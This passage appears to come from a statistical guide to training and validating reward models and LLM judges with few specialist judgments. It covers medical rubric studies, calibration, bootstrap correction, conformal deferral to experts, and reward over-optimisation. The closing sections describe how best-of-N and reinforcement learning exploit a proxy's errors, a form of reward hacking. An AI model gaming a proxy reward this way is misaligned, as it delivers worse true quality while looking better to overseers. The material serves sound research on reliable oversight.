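A rubric can't supply knowledge that the judge model lacks. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, adding a rubric raised the score only from 43.80% to 45.36%. An instruction to check the dose, for example, doesn't help if the model can't identify the right dose. Results on general benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well rubrics work in fields where the judge lacks knowledge. Xie and colleagues warn that criteria from general chat may miss the nuances of specialised domains.

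Seventy pairs may also be too few to reveal a specialty's rarer standards. If a criterion decides one comparison in 50, there is a 24% chance that it will decide none of the first 70. The method's stopping rule can't detect this, because it measures only how much new meaning the latest criteria add. Asking an expert to list rare but serious faults is probably more efficient than waiting for them to appear in the comparisons.

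The judge also gives verdicts, not calibrated probabilities. A developer who needs probabilities could have the judge score each answer on the five themes, then use the scores as features in a Bradley–Terry model. Fitting the five weights takes about 239 comparisons at a log loss of 0.60. That count applies only if the developer chose the themes before seeing the verdicts on those comparisons. If the developer used the same verdicts to pick the best five of 60 criteria, all 60 would count as candidate parameters.

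### Criteria checked by physicians

ClinAlign combines machine-written criteria with physician review. For each of the 7,034 questions, GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria based on the majority verdict of the three physicians. One physician revised the draft and another checked the changes. They accepted 75% of the rubrics in the first round and the rest within three rounds. The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about five and a half minutes and $2 per question.

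Lyu and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, with an LLM judge scoring its answers against the rubrics. They also condensed the revised rubrics into 119 reusable principles, such as stating clearly what nobody can know without an examination. GPT-5.1 used the principles to write rubrics for the original questions and for 16,872 new ones.

| Source of the rubrics | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench, all questions | LLMEval-Med safety and ethics |
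|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| 119 principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| 119 principles, with the new questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

On the hardest questions, the drafts account for most of the improvement, and physicians' revisions added only 1.7 points. The revisions added 4.1 points on HealthBench as a whole but lowered the safety score by 3.6. These results don't measure physicians' total contribution, because the drafts already relied on their verdicts and the table has no row for rubrics written without any physician input.

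The principles offer the clearest saving in physician time. At the same rate per question, physicians would have needed about 1,500 more hours to judge the extra 16,872 questions and revise the rubrics. But Lyu and colleagues distilled the principles from all 7,034 revised rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show that a few hundred would be enough. The method also assumes that GPT-5.1 knows enough medicine to turn a general principle into the right checks for a new question, which is reasonable for common complaints but risky for rare diseases.

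*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relied more heavily on language models to build a dataset of 50,000 medical preferences. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a rubric for each question, following instructions from experts. Medical professionals corrected the rubrics in batches of 500, and the corrected versions became examples for the next batch. By the end, 96.4% of the rubrics passed expert review. GPT-4.1 then applied them to the answers and agreed with experts 93.2% of the time.

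Their reward model compares answers on one criterion at a time, and a fixed rule combines the results. The answer with fewer safety violations wins. If the answers tie on safety, the rule compares their accuracy and completeness, and then qualities such as empathy. A rule like this can save a lot of data because an expert can state that safety comes first, so its weight doesn't have to be estimated from comparisons. Only 230 of the 5,505 single-criterion comparisons in their test set concern safety, so 300 such comparisons would include about 13, far too few for that estimate.

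The reward model was right on 86.55% of 795 test cases judged by licensed physicians, compared with 64.30% for Qwen3-8B, the model it was built on, and 76.42% for GPT-5. (The abstract attributes a 22.3-point gain to a language model trained with the reward model, but the figure matches the reward model's own gain in judging accuracy over Qwen3-8B.) The comparison favours the reward model because the same process produced the rubrics for training and testing. In a separate experiment on an existing medical dataset, UltraMedical, relabelling the training data with ProMedical's rubrics raised the score only from 80.5 to 81.9, or to 83.6 when the model also scored each criterion separately.

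ProMedical therefore shows that expert corrections can spread across a large dataset, but it doesn't show how to work with very few of them. A developer with 300 expert judgments couldn't complete one batch of corrections, let alone build the test set.

### When criteria make a judge worse

A rubric written without expert review can make a judge less accurate. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had two eight-billion-parameter models write their own rubrics and measured their accuracy as judges on four general benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for the judge based on Tulu 3 and rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for the one based on Qwen3.

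To find out why, they had GPT-5 grade several rubrics for each question, partly on how well each one separated the better answer from the worse one. They then compared the judges' accuracy on 300 questions that had at least one good rubric and one bad one.

| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3 | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

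Both judges follow a rubric even when it is bad. The grades took the correct answer into account, so the table shows extremes rather than the effect of a typical rubric. A random rubric made little difference.

Kawabata and Sugawara's solution is to train one model to write helpful rubrics and to train the judge to ignore misleading ones. This raised the averages to 58.3% and 78.5%, but it used about 5,000 comparisons with known verdicts. In a rare field, having an expert read the rubric takes less work. One expert can review 20 criteria in an hour, and deleting a wrong criterion corrects every later judgment that would have used it. The developer should still compare the judge's accuracy with and without the rubric, because criteria that an expert finds sensible may be too vague for a model to apply.

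### Asking for more than a choice

After spending ten minutes reading two answers, experts can say whether their preference is slight or clear, and this is the simplest extra information to collect. By a standard formula for ordered outcomes in clinical trials, 80 comparisons with four options (clearly A, slightly A, slightly B, clearly B) provide as much information as 100 plain choices between A and B, if experts use the four options equally often. This assumes that the signal is weak and that experts use the scale consistently.

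The gain in practice may be smaller. Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank, their method for learning the strength of preferences, on MultiPref. Using annotators' stated preference strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Response times, which had reduced the amount of data needed in the simulations, gave no useful signal with real people. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the times were misleading because annotators also had to fill in ratings and justifications. Developers who want to use response times should therefore record the choice before asking for anything else.

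Agreement among annotators worked better. Four people had judged each MultiPref pair, and treating pairs with more agreement as stronger preferences raised accuracy by 3.0 points. A model trained this way needed about 30% fewer pairs to match a standard one. But 210 pairs with four verdicts each take 840 judgments, so the method reduces the number of cases needed but doesn't save expert time. It suits a field with few cases, or a dataset that already has several verdicts per pair.

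Stated reasons look more promising. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments with coloured cubes, a model given reasons for only a quarter of its comparisons was right 78% of the time after the colours were swapped, against 54% for a standard model without reasons. Their method uses a frozen language model to turn a reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in feature space, then splits each robot movement's features into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training teaches the model to predict the choice from the first part and penalises any difference the remainder makes between the two movements' scores. Colour should fall in the remainder.

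Experts comparing long answers will give many different reasons, and no single reason will explain all their choices. Hwang and colleagues have a looser version of their method for such cases, which only encourages the stated reason to count for more than the rest. They tested it on two robot tasks with four or five reasons each and a misleading background colour. After they swapped the backgrounds, it predicted 79% and 90% of preferences correctly, compared with 23% and 11% for a standard model.

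The simulator generated these reasons from its own reward function, so they were always relevant. A surgeon's explanation may leave out much of what influenced the choice, and the language model has to interpret it correctly. Still, reasons take little time to collect. If writing one takes a minute, reasons for 300 comparisons take five hours, the same as 30 more comparisons at ten minutes each. The reasons also give the developer a list of candidate criteria in the experts' own words.

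### Sending only the hard cases to experts

An LLM judge can label thousands of pairs, so the experts can check only the ones it probably got wrong. The saving depends on how well the developer can identify those pairs. Suppose the judge labels 1,000 pairs and gets 20% wrong, and the experts check the 200 labels in which it is least confident and correct any errors. The table assumes that the judge's confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong labels, and that the experts are always right. The c-statistic is the chance that the judge is less confident in a wrong label than in a right one.

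| c-statistic | Wrong labels the experts see | Labels still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no better than chance) | 20% | 16% |
| 0.58 | 27% | 15% |
| 0.75 | 45% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 67% | 7% |

At 0.75, 200 expert judgments produce 1,000 labels, of which 89% are right. If the remaining errors were random and the signal weak, these labels would be as useful for fitting weights as about 600 correct ones, so experts would need to make only a third as many judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas could predict disagreement among HealthBench physicians at 0.58, and at that level choosing the pairs is barely better than picking them at random.

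However, an LLM judge's errors are seldom random. If it always prefers an outdated treatment, it will be confident each time, so none of those pairs will reach an expert, and the reward model will learn the preference from hundreds of consistent labels. Selective labelling therefore requires a judge with enough knowledge of the field to be uncertain where it is likely to be wrong. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiments, filtering by LLM judges alone barely improved the reward model.

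Choosing pairs by their features, as Shen, Sun and Ton do, depends less on the judge because it aims to find informative comparisons rather than the judge's mistakes. With either approach, the developer should also send the experts some randomly chosen pairs. Only these can reveal errors that the judge makes with confidence. They also show how predictable the experts' choices are on ordinary cases, whereas hard pairs alone would make those choices look less predictable than they are.

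## How many judgments does it take to check the model, and which verdicts can be relied on?

The simplest way to check a reward model is to measure its accuracy on fresh expert comparisons. If the true accuracy is a, the number of comparisons needed to measure it to within a margin m (with 95% confidence) is

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / m²

For an accuracy of 75% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 289 comparisons.

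| Fresh comparisons | Margin of error at 75% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 84 | 9.3 points |
| 200 | 6.0 points |
| 289 | 5.0 points |
| 500 | 3.8 points |
| 1,153 | 2.5 points |

Choosing between two reward models takes more judgments than checking one. If their true accuracies are 75% and 70%, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of pairs, the developer needs to test both on the same set of about 460 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Disagreement among experts also keeps the best possible accuracy below 100%. When experts agree 60% of the time, the highest achievable accuracy may be only 72%.

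*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had three general practitioners compare pairs of AI answers to 1,026 questions about medical images, and then tested 32 models as judges. The paper also checked how well the doctors agreed with each other on 84 cases drawn at random from the uncertain ones, and reports that at least two of the three agreed every time. That result was guaranteed, because when three people each choose between two answers, at least two must agree. The more informative result is that all three agreed completely on most of the six qualities they judged, such as accuracy and relevance. The models' overall scores come from the full set and have a margin of error of about three points. Scores for a single organ system come from 80 cases at most, so their margin is about 11 points.

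### Why calibration takes more data

Accuracy is a single proportion, so every comparison helps to measure it. Checking calibration means finding out whether the model is right 60% of the time when it predicts 60%, 95% of the time when it predicts 95%, and so on. Each comparison helps with only part of that range.

A monitor that acts only on a model's confident predictions depends on how often the expert agrees with them. Suppose a calibrated model has an accuracy of 75% and its score gaps follow a bell curve. It will be at least 90% confident in its prediction on about 54 of 289 test comparisons. If the expert agrees with 51 of those, the true agreement rate on such predictions could be anywhere from 85% to 98%.

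In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) calculate how many patients are needed to validate a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Measuring the c-statistic to within 0.05 takes 347 patients. Measuring the calibration slope to within 0.15 takes 949, and to within 0.1 takes 2,137. They also simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each, using a model whose predictions were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across these studies. Older rules of thumb ask for at least 100 or 200 patients with the outcome and as many without it. Riley and colleagues consider these a starting point at best, because the right number depends on how widely the predictions vary.

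By the same formula, measuring a model's slope to within 0.15 takes about 760 comparisons if the model is 75% accurate and about 1,200 if it is 67% accurate. These are new calculations, and they again assume that the gaps follow a bell curve. With 289 comparisons, the margin of error for the 75% accurate model is 0.24, so a perfectly calibrated model could easily appear to have a slope of 0.8.

Small tests overstate calibration error, the average distance between predicted and observed frequencies, because it can't be negative and so chance pushes it up. If a developer sorts 289 comparisons into five bands of confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model will show an error of about 0.04. With 84 comparisons, the error will be about 0.08.

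The 2026 measurements of published reward models cover many more cases, but they measure something slightly different. Thies and colleagues used RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four answers and one is correct. They converted each model's scores into four probabilities and compared these with how often each answer was correct. Calibration tracked accuracy most closely in the categories for safety and staying on topic, and least closely in mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest that confidence is less informative in those last two because a small slip can make an answer completely wrong.

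A low calibration error on this test is weak evidence for a specialist monitor, because a model that gave every answer a 25% chance would have zero error. The benchmark also has fixed correct answers, while specialists often disagree. The probabilities may also be miscalculated. The paper's formula divides each raw score by the sum of the four scores, but the Bradley–Terry model requires exponentiating them first, though this may only be loose notation.

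### Should the developer hold back part of the data?

A developer with 500 comparisons who sets aside 289 for testing has 211 left for training. At a log loss of 0.60, the shrinkage formula allows about four freely fitted weights with 211 comparisons and ten with 500. The test would therefore measure a much poorer model fairly well. If the developer then retrains on all 500, the test result applies to the earlier model, which will not be used.

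*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) advises against splitting for this reason, as did Riley and colleagues' 2020 guide. Splitting a small dataset leaves two that are each too small, while a model trained on a very large dataset overfits so little that splitting adds nothing. Splitting also tempts researchers to repeat the random split until the result looks good.

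Collins and colleagues used records of 20,207 trauma patients to demonstrate the problem. They drew samples of different sizes and fitted models with four real predictors of death and ten useless ones. A model fitted to all the patients had a c-statistic of 0.815. In small samples, the c-statistic on the training data ranged from 0.7 to almost 1. When they trained on 70% of a small sample and tested on the rest, the results varied widely and were too low on average. The estimates came closest to 0.815 when they trained on the whole sample and corrected for overfitting by bootstrapping.

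### Bootstrap correction, step by step

The bootstrap correction estimates how much a model's performance on its own training data flatters it. For a reward model with 500 comparisons, the steps are:

1. Train the model on all 500 and measure its accuracy on the same 500. Suppose this is 79%.
2. Draw 500 comparisons at random from the original 500, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
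3. Train a new model on this sample, repeating every choice made the first time, including any selection of features or tuning.
4. Measure the new model's accuracy on its own sample and on the original 500. The difference is the optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 500 times.
6. Average the optimism. If the new models average 81% on their own samples and 77% on the original data, it is four points.
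7. Subtract it from the figure in step 1, which gives 75%.

The same procedure works for log loss or the calibration slope. If the comparisons share answers, the developer should resample whole groups of linked comparisons.

The correction removes the average effect of overfitting, but not the error from a dataset that is unrepresentative by chance. In the earlier example, an expert picked the answer citing a guideline in nine of ten comparisons, when the true rate was 70%. Nearly every bootstrap model also learns to prefer the citing answer. These models average 90% on both their own samples and the original data, so the estimated optimism is zero and the "corrected" accuracy is still 90%. A corrected figure therefore still has a margin of error, which for 500 comparisons is unlikely to be much below the 3.8 points that 500 fresh ones would give.

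The bootstrap correction can also fail when a fine-tuned model memorises its training data. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original comparisons. Suppose a model memorises all of these but gets only 65% of new comparisons right. It scores 100% on its bootstrap sample. On the original data it scores 87%, because it gets right the 63% it has seen and 65% of the rest. The estimated optimism is therefore 13 points (100 − 87) when it should be 35 (100 − 65). A similar problem may explain why the bootstrap correction was inaccurate in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, a study of suicide prediction with random forests. The study recommends checking the correction against cross-validation.

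For a fine-tuned reward model, cross-validation is probably the better default, because it tests each model only on comparisons it wasn't trained on. Collins and colleagues accept splitting the data when retraining a model repeatedly would take too much computation, but that is rarely the case with datasets this small. At the speed of Tao and colleagues' experiments, ten rounds of cross-validation with 500 comparisons would take about an hour on one graphics processor, and 500 bootstrap rounds would take about two days.

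### What resampling can't detect

Every resampled dataset comes from the original verdicts, so resampling can't reveal how the model will do on different material. If all 500 comparisons concern adults and the hospital then uses the model for children, neither method will detect a drop in accuracy. Collins and colleagues describe an independent test of the Framingham risk score for heart disease, which official British guidance recommended at the time. The test found that the score's predictions were systematically wrong.

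Resampling also cannot detect an error that all the experts share. If every surgeon on the panel learned a technique that has since proved harmful, the model will learn to prefer it, and that preference will look correct in every check against the panel's verdicts. Only evidence from outside the panel, such as patients' outcomes or the views of experts trained elsewhere, can expose the error.

Developers can test for some changes with the data they have. Collins and colleagues recommend leaving out one group at a time, such as a hospital or region, and testing the model on that group. The developers of the covid-19 model did this with nine UK regions and found c-statistics between 0.75 and 0.77. With a reward model, a developer can leave out one expert at a time, or all the answers from one language model. With five experts and 100 comparisons each, the margin of error for each expert is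 about 8.5 points, which is small enough to notice if the model fails badly for one of them.

### Stretching expert verdicts with an LLM judge

An LLM judge can label thousands of test pairs cheaply, but its mistakes bias the result. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of expert verdicts to remove that bias. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for a refined version called PPI++. Applied to a reward model's accuracy, it is

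corrected accuracy = E + λ × (J₂ − J₁)

E is how often the reward model agrees with the experts on the pairs they judged. J₁ is how often it agrees with the LLM judge on those same pairs, and J₂ is the same figure for the pairs that only the LLM judged. The method chooses λ, the weight given to the LLM judge, to minimise the uncertainty.

Suppose experts judge 200 pairs, and the LLM judges those and another 5,000. The reward model agrees with the experts on 72% of the 200 pairs. It agrees with the LLM on 62% of the 200 and 65% of the 5,000, which suggests the 200 were slightly harder than the rest. With λ = 0.48, the corrected accuracy is 72 + 0.48 × (65 − 62), or 73.4%.

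The benefit depends on how often the LLM agrees with the experts. The table shows new calculations for a reward model with 75% accuracy, assuming the LLM's errors are unrelated to the reward model's.

| LLM judge agrees with experts | Expert verdicts that 200 are worth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| No LLM judge | 200 | 6.0 points |
| 60% | 206 | 5.9 points |
| 70% | 227 | 5.6 points |
| 80% | 280 | 5.1 points |
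| 90% | 444 | 4.0 points |

A judge that agrees with experts 70% of the time reduces the number of expert verdicts needed by 27, no matter how many pairs it labels. If it agrees 90% of the time, it more than doubles the value of the experts' work.

For pass/fail judgments, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older correction from medical testing:

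true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes, and q₀ is the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects. If q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.7 and the judge passes 60% of answers, the true pass rate is 0.3/0.6, or 50%.

This correction can leave a larger margin of error than using no LLM judge. Suppose the developer estimates q₀ and q₁ from 200 expert verdicts, half on acceptable answers and half on unacceptable ones. Even with unlimited LLM labels, the margin of error is 8.9 points. If the 200 verdicts came from a random sample of answers instead, the margin would be 6.9 points using the verdicts alone and 5.5 using PPI++. Lee and colleagues report that about 200 labels can produce an interval less than ten points wide with the same q₀ and q₁. But in their example the judge passes 30% of answers, which is what it would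 pass if none were acceptable. The estimate is therefore zero, and the interval is narrow because it can't extend below zero.

Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it allows the expert-checked answers to come from a different mix than the answers under test, whereas PPI++ becomes biased when the mixes differ. But the older formula requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, and those rates may change when the developer tests a different system. Suppose system A is right 50% of the time, and the judge has the error rates above. System B is right only 45% of the time, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, and the judge passes half of them. The judge then passes 68% of B's answers. Correcting this with the error rates measured on A gives 63%, so B appears to be 13 points better than A when it is actually 5 points worse.

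Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two LLM judges graded two smaller models' answers to exam questions in mathematics and biology. Fiedler measured each judge's quality as the share of right answers it passed minus the share of wrong answers it passed, so 0 means its verdicts are uninformative and 1 is perfect. One judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 on one model's biology answers but only 0.09 on the other's. The correction divides by this number, so at 0.09 an error of one point in the judge's pass rate becomes an error of about 11 points. Using the same error rates for both models could therefore produce a confident result in the wrong direction, so anyone comparing two systems should have experts check answers from both.

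### How well do LLM judges match specialists?

Judges were less reliable in biology than in mathematics in all four of Fiedler's pairings. In medicine, Ding and colleagues found that open models with up to 13 billion parameters agreed with the doctors 51% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best commercial models did only moderately well, and some models built for medicine barely beat chance. According to the table above, a judge in the 51% to 65% range adds almost nothing to 200 expert verdicts.

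Those models date from 2023 to 2025 and were tested on questions involving images, and current models are much more capable. GPT-5 agreed with physicians on 76% of the text cases in Geng and colleagues' ProMedical test. At that rate, using the judge would make 200 expert verdicts about as informative as 250. Neither figure is a safe guide to a rarer specialty, but the developer can measure how well the judge does there by comparing its verdicts with the 200 expert ones.

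Adding a second LLM judge is a poor substitute for an expert. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked several language models whether summaries were faithful to the original articles. They matched the human ratings 70% to 74% of the time. If two such judges made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on about 60% of summaries. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89%, while the human raters agreed on 73%. Some of the shared "mistakes" may be errors in the human ratings, but the judges clearly respond to the same features of a text, so agreement between them is weak evidence that an expert would agree. A smaller model trained on human ratings for this task had a correlation of 0.59 with them, compared with 0.50 for the best LLM judge.

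### Finding unstable verdicts

A model can pass all these checks and still be unreliable on individual cases. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) simulated 1,000 teams that each built a model from a different sample of 100 patients, using the lasso with one useful predictor and ten useless ones. For one patient with a true risk of about 50%, the predictions ranged from 14% to 85%. With 385 patients per team, the models' overall calibration was fairly stable, but predictions for individuals still varied widely.

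A team has only one dataset, so Riley and Collins use the bootstrap to imitate the others. The team retrains the model on at least 200 resampled datasets, applies every version to the same patients, and measures how much each patient's prediction varies. Riley and Collins tried this with data on deaths after a heart attack, using 752 patients, the formula's minimum for seven predictors. For patients with a predicted risk of 40%, the resampled models' predictions ranged from about 20% to 60%.

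They also tested the common practice of holding back data to recalibrate a model. When they used 300 of the 752 patients to recalibrate a random forest, individual predictions moved by an average of 4.5 percentage points, up from 1.9, because both parts of the data had become too small.

Riley and Collins propose a classification instability index, which is the share of resampled models that put a case on the other side of a decision threshold from the original model. Suppose a monitor acts without an expert when it gives one answer at least a 90% chance of being better, and it gives a new answer 93%. With ten freely fitted weights and 150 training comparisons, about a quarter of retrained models would put a typical 93% answer below 90%. With 478 comparisons, about 11% would. These are new estimates from the textbook formula for the uncertainty in a score gap, and they are probably low because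 large gaps tend to be more uncertain. A developer can send any verdict with a high index to an expert, even if the model's stated confidence is above the threshold.

A stable verdict can still be wrong. A model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly stable, and so is one that always prefers the longer answer because the longer answer happened to be better throughout the training data. The index measures only how much a verdict depends on which comparisons the developer collected.

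### When to defer to an expert

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong. The developer takes expert comparisons that were not used in training and records the probability the model gave to each expert's choice. With 99 comparisons and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the tenth lowest of these probabilities. If that is 35%, the developer lists, for each new pair, every answer to which the model gives at least a 35% chance. If only one answer is listed, the model's verdict is used, and if both are, an expert decides.

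Averaged over many possible sets of 99 pairs, the list will include the expert's choice at least 90% of the time, as long as the new pairs come from the same source as the 99. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between about 83% and 95%.

The guarantee also allows the model to be wrong on more than 10% of the pairs it decides alone. A list with both answers always includes the expert's choice, so all the errors fall on those pairs. If the model sends half the pairs to experts, it could be wrong on 20% of the rest and still meet the 90% target.

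A developer who wants to limit errors among the model's own decisions can fix a confidence threshold, have experts judge a random sample of pairs above it, and count the model's errors. The table shows how many pairs the experts must judge to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below a given limit.

| Error rate to rule out | If the experts find no errors | If they find one | If they find two |
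|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Computing the model's confidence takes no expert time, so experts need not judge pairs below the threshold. Most specialist projects can collect 59 verdicts, but few can collect 299, so they can seldom support a claim that a monitor is 99% reliable.

Trying several thresholds on the same verdicts and keeping the best one would invalidate the guarantee. To avoid this, the developer can test the thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. The guarantee then holds in full for the last threshold that passed. In some fields, no threshold will pass. For example, if experts pick the more popular answer only 72% of the time on every pair, no threshold can bring the error rate below 28%, and the monitor should send everything to an expert.

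The guarantee also stops holding when the answers change, for example after an update to the system that the monitor checks. The cases that the monitor sends to experts won't reveal this, because they include none of its confident decisions. A developer can also have experts review a random sample of the confident decisions. If the error rate has risen from 5% to 15%, a sample of 20 has a 96% chance of containing at least one error, but it would have a 64% chance even if nothing had changed. With 100 reviews, the developer would expect about 15 errors instead of five, a difference that chance rarely produces.

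## How hard can one optimise against a model trained on few judgments?

A reward model can pass accuracy and calibration checks and still fail when a developer uses it to choose outputs. This can happen because the checks cover typical answers, while optimisation picks the highest-scoring ones, including any the model overrates.

Suppose a reward model gives a very high score to a kind of bad answer that makes up one in 200 answers. A test with 289 comparisons contains 578 answers, and about three of them are of this kind. They lower measured accuracy by at most about one percentage point, which is within the test's five-point margin of error. Best-of-16 sampling has an 8% chance of including such an answer, which would then be chosen for its high score. The chance rises to 39% for best-of-100 and 92% for best-of-500.

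Researchers call this over-optimisation. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes it from overfitting. In over-optimisation, the score improves even on new answers, but it was never quite the right measure. With a few hundred comparisons the distinction blurs, because the reward model overfits to chance patterns, and these are among the errors that optimisation then exploits.

### The rise and fall of true quality

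The usual measure of how far optimisation has gone is the KL divergence between the optimised system and the original one. For each answer the optimised system produces, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, then average. The unit is the nat. A system that has become twice as likely to give each of its answers has moved ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For best-of-N, the standard formula is

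KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

which gives 0.6 nats for best-of-4, 1.8 for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000.

Gao and colleagues, whose large reward model stood in for the human expert, tracked true quality (the gold reward) as they optimised against smaller reward models (the proxies). With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: gold gain = d(α − βd)

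reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β ln d)

α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. In the best-of-N formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would reach its peak of 1 at 4 nats (about best-of-150), then fall to 0.75 at 9 nats and zero at 16. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

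One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Results on single questions are erratic, though, and best-of-30,000 chose a pothole, which had the highest gold score of all.

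Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so a safe limit on divergence, measured in nats, for one method is a poor guide to the safe limit for the other.

### Selecting for luck

Part of the lost gain has a simple explanation, known as regressional Goodhart. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) Let X be an answer's true reward and Z the reward model's error, so that the proxy score is X + Z. Suppose X and Z are independent and both follow bell curves with a mean of zero. The best prediction of X from the score is then a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of X with the score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is Var(X), because X and Z are independent, and the variance of the score is Var(X) + Var(Z). Therefore

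expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the reward model's errors vary as much as true quality does, half the apparent gain comes from error. With a standard deviation of 1 for true quality, the response chosen by best-of-16 has an average proxy score of 2.5 but an average true reward of 1.25. A perfect reward model would raise the average true reward to 1.77.

The ratio is a shrinkage factor. For a reward model with ten freely fitted weights, 300 comparisons and a log loss of 0.60, the textbook formula for uncertainty in the weights gives an error variance in the score gaps of about 0.16 times the variance of the true gaps. This makes the ratio 0.86. The medical shrinkage formula gives 0.85 for the same case. A developer can multiply the gain predicted from the scores by either figure to discount it.

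This explanation doesn't account for the later decline, because multiplying by a positive constant can make the gain smaller than predicted, but a higher score still always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes answers outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were better throughout the training set, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where length helps. A calibration test on ordinary answers would not detect this.

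### How the limit grows with the number of comparisons

More training data raised the peak and reduced over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but they found no clean formula for how α and β depend on it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They imagine a large universe of possible responses, each with its own independent true quality, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a share q of them relevant. The developer has n comparisons and may move the system by at most K nats. The average gain in true quality then satisfies

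gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2qn)})

The first limit, K, comes from the divergence budget. A system that starts with no information about quality can gain at most σ√(2K) by moving K nats. The second limit comes from the data, because the n comparisons involve at most 2n responses. About 2qn of these are relevant to a given prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The developer can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2qn random draws, and the maximum of m draws from a bell curve grows roughly as √(2 ln m).

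Whichever limit is lower applies. The paper therefore recommends a K that grows in line with ln(qn), because a smaller K leaves information in the comparisons unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The table shows new calculations from the upper bound, using assumed values of q.

| Share of responses relevant to a prompt (q) | Useful budget with 500 comparisons | Equivalent best-of-N | Maximum gain with 500 comparisons | Maximum gain with 50,000 comparisons |
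|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.7 nats | 4 | 1.2 σ | 3.0 σ |
| 0.01 | 2.4 nats | 29 | 2.2 σ | 3.7 σ |
| 0.1 | 4.6 nats | about 270 | 3.0 σ | 4.3 σ |

With q = 0.01, a hundred times more data raises the ceiling only from 2.2 to 3.7 standard deviations. A developer can't use the table to choose N, because the useful budget depends heavily on q and nobody has measured q for a specialist field.

These figures are also upper limits, so the actual gain could be smaller. The paper proves that a gain of this order is achievable only when q√(2n) is at least 4, which takes 80,000 comparisons when q = 0.01. However, the setup assumes that each response's quality is independent, so a verdict on one response reveals nothing about a similar one. A pretrained reward model can generalise from answers it has seen to ones it hasn't, so it might exceed these limits.

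Aouad and colleagues tested the shape of the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the expert and models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, split them into 300 separate pairs per prompt, and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true gain each trained proxy reached.

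For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(ln n), where n is the number of training comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain between training sizes. A curve in √n explained 80.3% and a straight line in n explained 57.1%. The √(ln n) curve fitted similarly well for the larger proxies, and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing responses. On such a curve, going from 500 to 5,000 comparisons adds about as much peak gain as going from 5,000 to 72,000.

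The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well, at 99.0%, though the square root did detectably better for the larger ones. When the researchers added noise that flipped 33.6% of the labels, the fit for the two smaller proxies fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and the plain logarithm fitted the smallest slightly better.
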